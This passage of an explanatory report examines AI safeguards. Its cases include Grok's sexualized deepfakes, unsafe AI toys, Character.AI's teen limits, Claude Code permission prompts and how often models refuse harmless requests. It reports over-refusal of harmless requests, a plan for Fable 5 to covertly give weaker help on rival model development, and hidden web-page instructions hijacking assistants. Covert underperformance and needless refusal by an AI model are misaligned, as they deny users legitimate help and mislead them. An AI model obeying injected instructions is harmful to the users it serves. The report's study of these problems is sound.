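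A later and larger study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), sampled two million of Grok's public conversations between February 19 and March 27. About 50,000 of them included an image made by Grok that the researchers could analyze. An AI model flagged those in which Grok had complied with a user's request for a sexualized picture of a real person, and a human annotator checked each one. This check confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the conversations analyzed. The share was 2.94% when requests from users who said the picture showed themselves were excluded.

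The January estimates of 41% and 65% are not directly comparable with the 3% figure, because they counted any sexualized image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request that Grok had fulfilled. But the gap is so wide that the share very probably fell a good deal. Cases still appeared throughout the five weeks, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) still reported explicit images on the platform.

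A narrow rule wasn't enough, apparently because users asked for many kinds of edits. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, while 54.1% involved some other or broader change to a sexualized outfit. Users also asked for sheer fabric, an open button or a different pose. Each of these edits can look harmless by itself, so a filter that checks only the latest message will miss their combined effect. It has to consider the original photograph and the whole conversation.

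Account-level monitoring might have helped too. Nine users accounted for 20.3% of the confirmed cases, and the 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2%. Banning the most active users would have prevented a substantial share of cases, although those users could have opened new accounts.

### Why the people pictured could not protect themselves

Before Grok was available on X, anyone making and spreading a fake sexual image had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image and post it somewhere else. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok combined these steps in one public reply to a photograph that was often already on the platform.

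The woman in the photograph took no part in this. Even if she kept her pictures off X, anyone with a copy could upload it. In most cases she would find out only after the image was public. On January 5, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture that was already public.

Reporting an image afterwards did not reliably get it removed either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which X removed no nonconsensual sexual images within three weeks of their being reported as such, but quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement. The audit predates the Grok images, so X may have responded differently in January.

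Private individuals were targeted as well as public figures. Fontana and colleagues put the share of private individuals at 22.7%, but that figure is unreliable because the AI model that assigned people's public roles was correct in only 52% of the cases humans checked. The model classified gender presentation much more accurately, and about four in five targets appeared feminine.

### When to rely on a built-in protection

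Users can reasonably rely on a built-in protection if outsiders have tested the current version, with the settings ordinary users get, and found that it rarely fails. ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play comes close to this standard, but its parental alerts do not, so the absence of an alert is not reliable evidence that a child is safe.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what the protection does. One failed refusal may be enough to produce a fake image, and a determined user can keep asking. If a refusal fails 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding. A chatbot that fails to refer a teenager in crisis to help can still do so after the next message. If it missed one in four referrals independently, it would miss three in a row about 2% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a teenager who hints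 at a problem once is likely to hint again in the same way, and the chatbot is likely to miss it again. For some teenagers, a later referral also comes too late.

Companies therefore need to publish more than one failure rate. The Reuters test found that Grok fulfilled most of the abusive requests it received, while Fontana and colleagues found abusive images in 3% of image conversations. The first kind of rate measures how strong a safeguard is, and the second measures how much harm gets through in ordinary use. A company that published only the second could make a very weak safeguard look good, because most people never ask for anything abusive.

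For a chatbot that teenagers use, the most useful figures would be:

- the share of harmful requests it fulfills and of warranted crisis referrals it misses, for each type of harm and for long conversations as well as short ones;
- the number of harmful answers per million conversations;
- the share of minors whom age prediction leaves in the adult version, how long they stay there, and the share of adults it misplaces;
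- the share of teenagers with a linked parent, the share of serious cases that lead to an alert, and how long the alert takes;
- the share of harmless requests it blocks.

OpenAI has started adding tests for users under 18 to its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The tests cover how a model handles subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. They can't show whether the teen version switches on for a 13-year-old or whether an alert reaches a parent.

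The public also cannot rely on a company's own account of which risks matter. According to Vergnolle, none of the three annual risk reports X has published under European law mentions Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Independent researchers can correct such judgments only for content they can see. Fontana and colleagues collected Grok's public replies through ten accounts they had created for the purpose, but could not see what people were making privately in the app.

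## What protection depends on app builders?

Age prediction and parental alerts are features of the ChatGPT app, so they don't come with OpenAI's models. A company that builds its own product on one of those models gets the refusals OpenAI trained into the model, but it has to add its own age checks and alerts if it wants them.

The app builder also decides most of what surrounds a conversation. It chooses the product's intended users, the character the model plays, and the model's standing instructions. It decides how much of past conversations to store and send back to the model, which users experience as the app's memory. It controls whether the app sends notifications to draw people back, what happens when someone mentions suicide, and whether the assistant can open the user's email or charge their card.

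### What the model developer can't see

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can scan the text going in and out. But that text may not show that the model is answering through a teddy bear labeled "ages 3 and up". If the toy converts speech to text first, the model also doesn't receive the voice, which could have indicated that the speaker is a small child.

A model developer could ask app builders how they plan to use its models and whether their product is for children. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that when the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, signed up for developer accounts in early 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the group planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot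 that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Asking won't stop a company that lies, but it would give the model developer a list of children's products to check.

### One model in three products

Suppose three companies build on the same model, and it gives the same two replies in each product:

| Product | Instructions for lighting a match | "Don't go yet, I'll miss you" |
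|---|---|---|
| Homework helper for teenagers | Useful before a chemistry lesson | Out of place |
| Romantic companion for adults | Harmless to most users, but not to one who has talked about starting a fire | Welcome to many users, but it can keep a lonely person talking |
| Talking toy for three-year-olds | Could lead to a house fire | The child may believe the toy is sad |

A model that refused to explain matches to anyone would protect toddlers, but it would also deny chemistry students an explanation. A company that makes an AI toy knows that its customers are small children, so it can block the subject in the toy alone, with little loss to its users.

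The toymaker can also avoid open-ended conversation altogether. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual report on toy safety (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015. It picked its replies from thousands of prewritten lines, so it could not explain how to light a match unless somebody had written that line. Scripts don't solve every problem, though, and Mattel withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

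A companion app's pleas for the user to stay are harder to prevent, because the app's builder may profit from them. The model's developer could train the model to avoid such replies or forbid them in its terms, but the builder writes the app's instructions and can ask for a clingy character.

### Tests of AI toys

PIRG bought four AI toys in 2025 and fully tested three of them, because the fourth couldn't hold an internet connection. Curio's stuffed rocket Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot) and a small robot called Miko 3 usually dodged questions about dangerous objects or told the child to ask a grown-up. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, was much less consistent. It discussed sex at length and brought up new sexual topics unprompted.

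Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. The two toys may therefore have used models from the same developer, yet they behaved very differently. This suggests that the builders' own safeguards accounted for much of the difference, but doesn't prove it, because Curio doesn't say which model it uses and the toys' answers to the same question sometimes varied.

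OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of PIRG's report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, and The National (2025) reported that the company changed its Kumma toy after an internal safety audit. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven toys a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats.

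Other toys did worse. The GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives at home. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first test. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tries a toy for five minutes could easily miss the problem.

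It is tempting to credit OpenAI's suspension for Kumma's improvement. But FoloToy also faced terrible publicity, and a newer model may have helped.

Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) found that 27% of the answers from three toys, including Miko 3, were unsuitable for children. Testers look for problems, so the share in ordinary play is probably lower. Parents can't rely on a toy's settings either. PIRG found that a robotic pet called Ropet photographed a researcher while in "Minor Mode", a setting that its maker says prevents new photos.

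Shops can protect children without help from the toymaker or the model developer. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). The removals are a passive safeguard for families who haven't yet bought one of the toys, but they came only after the toys had gone on sale. Child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site that November. Many listings advertised a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18.

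### Character.AI's limits for teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with more than ten million characters that other users have created. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and introduce a new age-checking system, Fortune (2025) reported. This went further than a filter because it removed the risky feature for a whole age group. Only the app builder could have made this change, and it required nothing of teenagers or their parents.

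There seem to be no published figures on whether the change reduced harm. The available evidence concerns how many minors it reaches. By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes a court filing that quotes these figures from Kentucky's complaint against the company. The states behind the filing think the company probably recorded many other minors as adults. If as many minors had lied about their age as had told the truth, and the new check caught none of those who lied, the ban would cover only half of the minors.

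*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, says that users can easily sign up with a false age, though its evidence that minors still get in is anecdotal. It also mentions that new characters email users to draw them back, so the builder's notifications can undermine its own restrictions.

Telling a chatbot one's age isn't a dependable substitute for an age check. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collected users' accounts of companion apps. In one account, a user told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, and it continued using sexual language. A few such accounts can't show how common this is. Some users also felt that age restrictions took away something that helped them cope.

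According to the states' filing, the ban has two further gaps. It doesn't cover a feature called Stories, and a new owner could reverse it because it is voluntary. The second gap became a practical concern in October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would wind the platform down otherwise. Forty attorneys general asked for protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

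The bankruptcy also shows why the chats an app stores still matter after the conversation ends. Character.AI holds private chats about users' mental health and relationships, and *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories* (Bell, 2026) reports that state officials oppose their sale. Removing names may not protect users, because people mention their jobs, homes and habits in their chats. The states want users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale. This is an active safeguard, so it would not protect anyone who had forgotten their account. A builder that automatically deletes old chats would have far fewer to sell.

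### How developers police app builders

Developers can control what others build on their hosted models mainly by setting rules, supplying tools that detect harmful content, and cutting off builders who break the rules. OpenAI's policies require builders to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content. The company told PIRG it offers moderation tools and watches for violations, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether builders have to use the tools. OpenAI later said it also runs its own classifiers to help protect minors.

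OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it lets several toymakers build on its models. R.J. Cross, lead researcher at the consumer group PIRG, objects that this leaves child safety to companies nobody has vetted. There is a reasonable case for letting specialist companies adapt an adult model for children, since they know their customers better, but somebody has to check that they have done it properly. So far those checks have come largely from PIRG, which buys a few toys each year to test.

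Google forbids builders from using its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys on sale that were advertised as using Google's Gemini models. Some of these claims may be false, but Google could check them against its customer records, which outsiders can't see.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy quickly, but it is unclear how well the suspension worked. Months later, FoloToy still advertised access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have lied, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's free open-weight models.

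Even an effective cut-off may not stop the product, since Kumma's owners could already choose a different company's model through a web page. If a toymaker switches to a model with weaker refusals after a ban, the children who own the toy could be worse off. A ban protects them best when the toymaker also stops sales and repairs the toy, as FoloToy seems to have done.

### When someone alters an open-weight model

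Developers lose most of this control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model's refusals are learned behavior and depend on the same weights as its other abilities. Anyone who trains the model further can weaken its refusals while leaving its other skills largely intact. A builder who trains it for an unrelated task can also weaken them by accident, and may not notice without testing them again. The download doesn't include the filters that run on the developer's own computers, and a builder can ignore any filter the developer publishes separately.

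The developer can't see how people use these copies, and it can't recall them. Its best chance to act is before release, when it can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, test how the model behaves after people alter it, or decide not to publish. After release, the app builder has to supply the safeguards. Websites that host altered models can remove them, cloud companies can close accounts, and app stores can reject the apps. None of these measures stops a fraudster who runs an altered model at home, so the fraudster's targets depend on banks, phone networks and their own habits for protection.

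For a careful builder, an open-weight model can be as good a choice as a hosted one. A toymaker can test one version thoroughly and keep using it, whereas a hosted model may change. The toymaker can also keep children's conversations on its own computers. But it has to do all the work that a hosting developer would otherwise share.

### Asking permission before acting

Some assistants can send messages, spend money or delete files. The usual safeguard is a confirmation prompt before each action.

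The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, which runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of its permission prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

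Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence that people stop reading. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

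Adding the testers to the automated check would have made almost no difference. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Together they would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells an assistant that gets more done without interruptions. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Real users may be more careful, though 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or turned them off for a type of command. Drivers bypassed the seat belt buzzer in much the same way.

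The automated check also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real use and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic concedes that the check may be worse than manual review for someone who reviews every action carefully. In October 2026 the company announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps, so it now affects many people who never write code.

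An app's settings can also limit the damage when a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the assistant. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, tried such attacks on July 2026 versions of AI assistants, including attempts at financial fraud and data theft. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding app, 19% succeeded when the app gave the model full access, and 5.8% succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Since the model was the same, the reviewer probably prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Against three Claude models, about 0.09% of attacks succeeded without Anthropic's check and none succeeded with it, so most of the protection must have come from the models' training.

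### Narrow permissions and spending limits

Narrow default permissions restrict what the assistant can do, so they still work when the user has stopped reading. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the assistant edit files inside the current project, where programmers can normally undo a change, and checks most actions that reach outside the project. The mode is designed never to approve sending passwords or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

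A spending limit applies the same idea to money. If an assistant can spend at most $100 a month, its mistaken purchases can't cost the user more than that. If the user instead had to approve each purchase, and caught bad ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about 86% of the bad purchases would go through, whatever their price. The limit is more reliable if the bank or card company enforces it, because then a hijacked assistant can't raise it.

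The spending limit won't stop small unwanted purchases, and it will block a $400 flight that the user wants. The app can then ask the user to approve the flight. An exception for one purchase is safer than a permanently higher limit, which would also allow larger mistaken purchases later.

Messages are harder to limit because a single one can end a friendship or reveal a secret. An app can save drafts instead of sending them, write only to people the user already knows, or hold each message for a minute so that the user can cancel it. An approval prompt also makes more sense here if it appears rarely and shows the recipient and the full text. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual commands. They were evidently reading the plans, though they may often have disliked one without seeing any danger in it.

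No one seems to have published measurements of how well prompts or limits work for shopping and messages. An app builder could measure this fairly easily by inserting harmless test purchases, as Anthropic did with commands, and counting how many users approve.

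## What do automatic safeguards cost users?

A spending limit that stops a hijacked assistant also stops its owner from buying a $400 flight. Every automatic safeguard blocks some actions that users want, and this is the best argument for leaving more to users.

A vendor usually can't see why someone is asking a question, but the user knows the reason and bears the loss if the question goes unanswered. Vendors have a stronger incentive to prevent dangerous answers than to prevent refusals, because a dangerous answer can end up in the news or in court, while hardly anyone hears about a person who gave up after a refusal.

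Automatic safeguards can also weaken the skills people need when those safeguards are absent. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study had no control group, and it concerned a diagnostic aid rather than a safety filter. But someone whose chatbot filters out everything doubtful may likewise be less prepared for an app that doesn't.

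People may also get rid of a safeguard they resent, as American motorists did with the starter lock.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

The leading chatbots now refuse few harmless requests outright. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in seven languages that used harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The model refused none of them when it had no standing instructions, and 0.34% when it had the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. An earlier model, Sonnet 5, refused 0.59% without instructions and 1.54% with them.

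The instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%. If one in every 100 sensitive requests were harmful, then among 10,000 sensitive requests the instructions would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 wrong refusals, or about seven for each harmful answer prevented. Seven wrong refusals are worth accepting to prevent an answer that would have helped someone poison a relative, but not to prevent a tasteless joke.

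Harder tests give much higher refusal rates for harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with thousands of prompts. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in an older test, but between 15% and 45% in a newer one. Such tests deliberately use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so neither range is what an ordinary user would experience.

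Jordan also found that on one test, most of the blocks on Anthropic's Opus 5 came from a separate classifier, not the model. Anthropic's 0.34% figure excludes blocks by those classifiers, so it understates how often users are blocked.

Refusing more doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts. The model that refused the most still complied with 11.7% of harmful prompts, while one Qwen model refused only 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied with only 0.16% of harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the same lack of correlation among 72 models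 giving orders to a simulated care robot. They refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

Better models and filters can therefore prevent many wrong refusals without weakening protection. But making a given filter stricter will usually block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

### Biology questions and Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It did so because the model might help someone make a biological weapon and the classifier couldn't yet separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. As a result, people who wanted help with lab results, symptoms or homework got answers from a less capable Claude model.

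The average user would barely have noticed the safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. But the switches were concentrated among people with particular interests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

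In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these switches to an older model by about 85% in its own tests. It says the classifier still generally catches dangerous requests. Most of the earlier blocks were therefore avoidable in principle, though the company says waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Because the older model was also capable, most people got a weaker answer rather than none.

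Overblocking can also drive customers away, so that they lose the safeguards' protection. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

### Who bears the cost?

Wrong refusals affect some users more than others, and a low average rate can hide this. *HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu (about eight of 400 answers). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, so the gap between languages may be closing.

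Some models react to the mention of a group even when the prompt is harmless. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its refusal rate for harmless prompts in the same test. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, a related model treated the statement as possible discrimination.

A user's apparent politics can also affect how often a model refuses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of imaginary users who then asked about political topics. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of the time when the user seemed conservative, 1.6 times the rate for apparent liberals. It refused users with no evident politics almost as often as conservatives, at 33.3%, so it may be more accurate to say that the model favored liberals. The models tested were small, and the result may not hold for the leading chatbots.

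AI models can refuse to discuss the experiences of people who have lived through violence. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) reports that models refused, on average, 44% of requests to identify themes in interviews with survivors of shootings. Some models objected to graphic descriptions, although the researchers had explained their purpose. Slang and African American English in the interviews made refusal more likely, so a summary built from the remaining answers would have left out much of what the survivors said.

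Drug users may lose safety information when a chatbot refuses their questions. Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* argues that refusing every question about drug interactions pushes people toward less reliable sources. Some of them ask a chatbot because they are too ashamed to ask a doctor. The commentary suggests that chatbots follow the rule for American doctors, who may not prescribe illegal drugs but may counsel patients who take them. A chatbot would then explain how to test a drug for fentanyl but not how to make methamphetamine. This distinction is sensible, but the commentary does not measure how many people turn elsewhere after a refusal or what happens to them.

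The evidence on sexual health is thinner still. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some participants preferred chatbots to health professionals and often made decisions based only on a chatbot's answer. They worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some states. This is evidence of a fear rather than of how often chatbots refuse to answer, but these are people who might feel unable to ask anyone else.

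The wording of a justified refusal also matters when the user is in crisis. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were more empathetic than other refusals, but still more judgmental toward the user than clinical guidance recommends. Across all topics, over 90% of refusals from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models included an apology in early 2024, compared with between 0% and 4% two years later.

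### When a company changes a chatbot's personality

A safeguard can also take away something that users valued for its own sake. In February 2023, the companion app Replika ended erotic role-play with its characters without warning users. Lange cites research showing that the share of posts about mental health in the app's online community then rose about fivefold. The following month, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

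OpenAI also backed down after the protests over GPT-5's muted tone in August 2025, but it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer and later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal, but OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, cite an estimate that the retirement affected 800,000 people, eight times Fortune's figure.

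Such protests are hard to interpret. Someone who grieves the loss of a chatbot may have benefited from it, come to depend on it, or both. People who feel strongly are also more likely to post. Whatever the explanation, companies can avoid some of the distress by announcing the change earlier and giving people time to adjust.

Lange thinks the reason for the change matters too. He imagines a developer who believes that more pushback is good for users and makes its assistant push back more often, even though it expects to lose business. The developer has no selfish motive and announces the change in advance. Lange argues that it still exceeds its authority, because people signed up for an assistant, not for the company's idea of a good life. He thinks the company should consider offering an alternative setting. He makes exceptions for legal duties, preventing abuse, and protecting children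 and third parties.

A company can impose its priorities on users without telling them. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to recognize requests about developing rival advanced models and give less effective help without disclosing it. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible, as Willison (2026) reports. A user who doesn't know about a limit can't object to it or look for help elsewhere.

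### Does protection require watching everyone?

ChatGPT's age prediction system has to examine adults' accounts and conversations to find the teenagers among its users. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor must then submit a selfie or an identity document to get the ordinary version back. Altman conceded in 2025 that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, but thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

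Detecting distress raises the same problem with more sensitive material. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For every 100,000 users, a detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people in danger and about 1,000 who weren't, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

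Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what they trigger. A hotline number on the screen is a brief annoyance, but if a stranger reads the conversation or calls the police, the user can lose their privacy or their trust in the service, and may say nothing next time.

Protection against misuse can also require a company to keep users' data longer. People who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

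The best argument for some monitoring is that only the developer can see harm that builds slowly. A user who drifts into a delusion over several months reads one message at a time, while the developer can compare thousands of conversations. Lange argues that the developer therefore has a fiduciary duty to look, the kind a trustee owes to the person whose money they manage. A trustee can't escape blame by choosing not to read the accounts. On this view, a developer that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't try has failed its users, even if nobody could have prevented the harm.

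Lange also warns that this obligation to know is "a form of power over the user". To notice what users miss, the developer must observe them more closely, and it could use the same monitoring to keep them talking. He wants people with no commercial tie to the company to review its monitoring. He accepts that a system designed to protect privacy can legitimately limit what the developer learns, provided privacy is the real reason and not an excuse for remaining ignorant. Outsiders will struggle to tell which it is unless the company has to record its reasons.

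The developer can ease much of the conflict by studying groups instead of individuals. It can learn that long conversations with a certain model tend to become more delusional, and fix the model, without identifying anyone. The Petrie-Flom commentary recommends the same approach for drug questions, because tracking individuals discourages them from seeking help. But a parent can't learn from group statistics that a particular child is in danger.

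### Are unusual users treated as ill?

Bye and Kuhlmann argue that many of these systems rest on a flawed assumption: companies and regulators treat people with close, long-running relationships to chatbots as confused or vulnerable by default. If such a user disagrees, they take the disagreement as further evidence of the problem. This most harms people whose ways of thinking or socializing already differ from the norm, such as autistic users. Many of them know that they are talking to software, and some would otherwise have nobody to talk to.

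They compare this with addictive medicines. Most patients who take one don't become dependent, so doctors assess each patient instead of presuming all are compromised.

The objection is a good reason not to treat long conversations as a symptom. It is a weaker reason to let users' own accounts settle the matter, since people in the flattery experiment by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to advice that had distorted their judgment. The medical comparison is also awkward, because a company can't assess each user individually without watching each user closely. Bye and Kuhlmann themselves accept that apps which fake affection for profit endanger children and people in crisis.

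### Four views of one case

In a hypothetical case, a 35-year-old woman spends three hours every night with a warm, flattering companion chatbot. She says it eases her loneliness, but her sister thinks it is replacing her friends.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use compulsion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He didn't apply this principle to children. If a woman spends her evenings talking to a chatbot, her sister may argue with her, but nobody may stop her just for her own good. Mill did allow people to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since he presumably didn't want to fall into the river. If the app hides what it is doing, or pleads with the woman to stay each time she says goodbye, her choice isn't fully free either. Mill's principle therefore protects her decision to use the chatbot but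 not the company's manipulation of her.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein point out that something has to happen when people don't choose. They favor defaults that serve most people's interests and are easy to change. The app might start with a plainer manner and suggest stopping at midnight, and the woman could turn off either feature in a few seconds. Shoppers who object to fortified flour can similarly buy wholemeal. But most people never change a default, so whoever sets it decides for them, and here that is a company that may earn more if she stays up. Thaler and Sunstein would rule out any nudge that its designer wouldn't be willing to defend in public.

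Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in a 2017 article that policymakers should also consider "boosts", which build people's ability to decide for themselves. The woman might learn to leave her phone in the kitchen at eleven, or to ask the chatbot for her sister's side of a quarrel. These skills would still work if she switched apps or the company changed its settings. Boosts are most attractive when the people setting defaults have bad motives or don't know what users want. But she has to want to learn these skills, and the lessons on AI persuasion that worked in experiments haven't been shown to have lasting effects.

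The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body, set out a ladder of public-health measures in 2007. Each step up interferes more with people's choices and so needs a stronger justification.

| Step | What it could mean for her |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | The company studies heavy use across all its customers |
| Provide information | The app shows how many hours she spent last week |
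| Enable choice | It offers a less flattering style |
| Change the default | The less flattering style comes first |
| Use incentives | She pays less if she stays under an hour a day |
| Use disincentives | Extra hours cost more |
| Restrict choice | The app closes after two hours |
| Eliminate choice | The company withdraws companion chatbots |

The ladder roughly reverses Frieden's pyramid, which favors measures that reach everyone without effort on their part. The measures likely to protect the most people therefore often need the most justification. One weakness of the ladder is that its lowest step, leaving the chatbot alone, only seems neutral. It keeps in place the company's decision about how warm the chatbot should be.

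The evidence would more easily justify giving this woman a default she can change than a fixed limit, because she is an adult, the harm is uncertain, and she would bear most of it. A ban on manipulative goodbyes needs less justification than either, since it restricts the company and leaves her free to keep talking.

### Ways to reduce the cost

A model can give a partial answer instead of refusing. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions", which answer as much of a question as they safely can. Someone asking about a dangerous chemical might learn how to store it but not how to weaponize it. This helps users who need only general information more than those who need the dangerous detail itself.

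**Defaults that adults can change** suit matters of taste and risks that fall mainly on the user, such as a chatbot's tone, strong language or sexual fiction. They protect people who never open the settings, and adults who want something different can change them in a few seconds. They don't stop someone who wants to hurt another person.

**A delay before a risky change** helps people who might regret it. British rules for online gambling let customers lower their deposit limit at once but make them wait at least 24 hours to raise it. An AI app could treat spending limits the same way, or make someone wait a day before turning off break reminders. A delay would be wrong for urgent information, such as what to do about an overdose.

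Processing data on the user's device protects privacy better. Scam detection on phones already works this way, and the "child flag" that Ambrose favors would reveal to an app only that a user is underage, not who they are or what they talk about. But a company that never sees the conversations can't easily discover harm that builds slowly, so on-device processing works better for scams and age checks than for emotional dependence. Volunteers could partly fill this gap by sharing their data with researchers.

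Appeals matter most when a mistake lasts. An adult stuck in the teen version needs a quick way out that doesn't require handing over a passport, and a banned user needs a human to reconsider the decision. For a single refused question, an appeal is too slow, and an answer from a less capable model is more useful. OpenAI admits that its cybersecurity safeguards can create friction for harmless users, and it offers this fallback when they block a request to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how organizations working on biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for looser safeguards, an option that helps a hospital laboratory more than a patient with a question.

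Some limits should stay fixed whatever the user prefers. The woman in a sexual deepfake hasn't agreed to any risk, so the person making the picture shouldn't be able to switch off the filter. The filter also rarely gets in the way of honest users, because few people have a good reason to make a nude image from a stranger's photograph. Children need firmer limits than adults because they are less able to judge the risk and their parents may not have changed the settings. Those limits should still be narrow, because a 15-year-old can do without sexual role-play but may urgently need accurate answers about contraception, drugs or an abusive parent.

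## How should the law divide responsibility?

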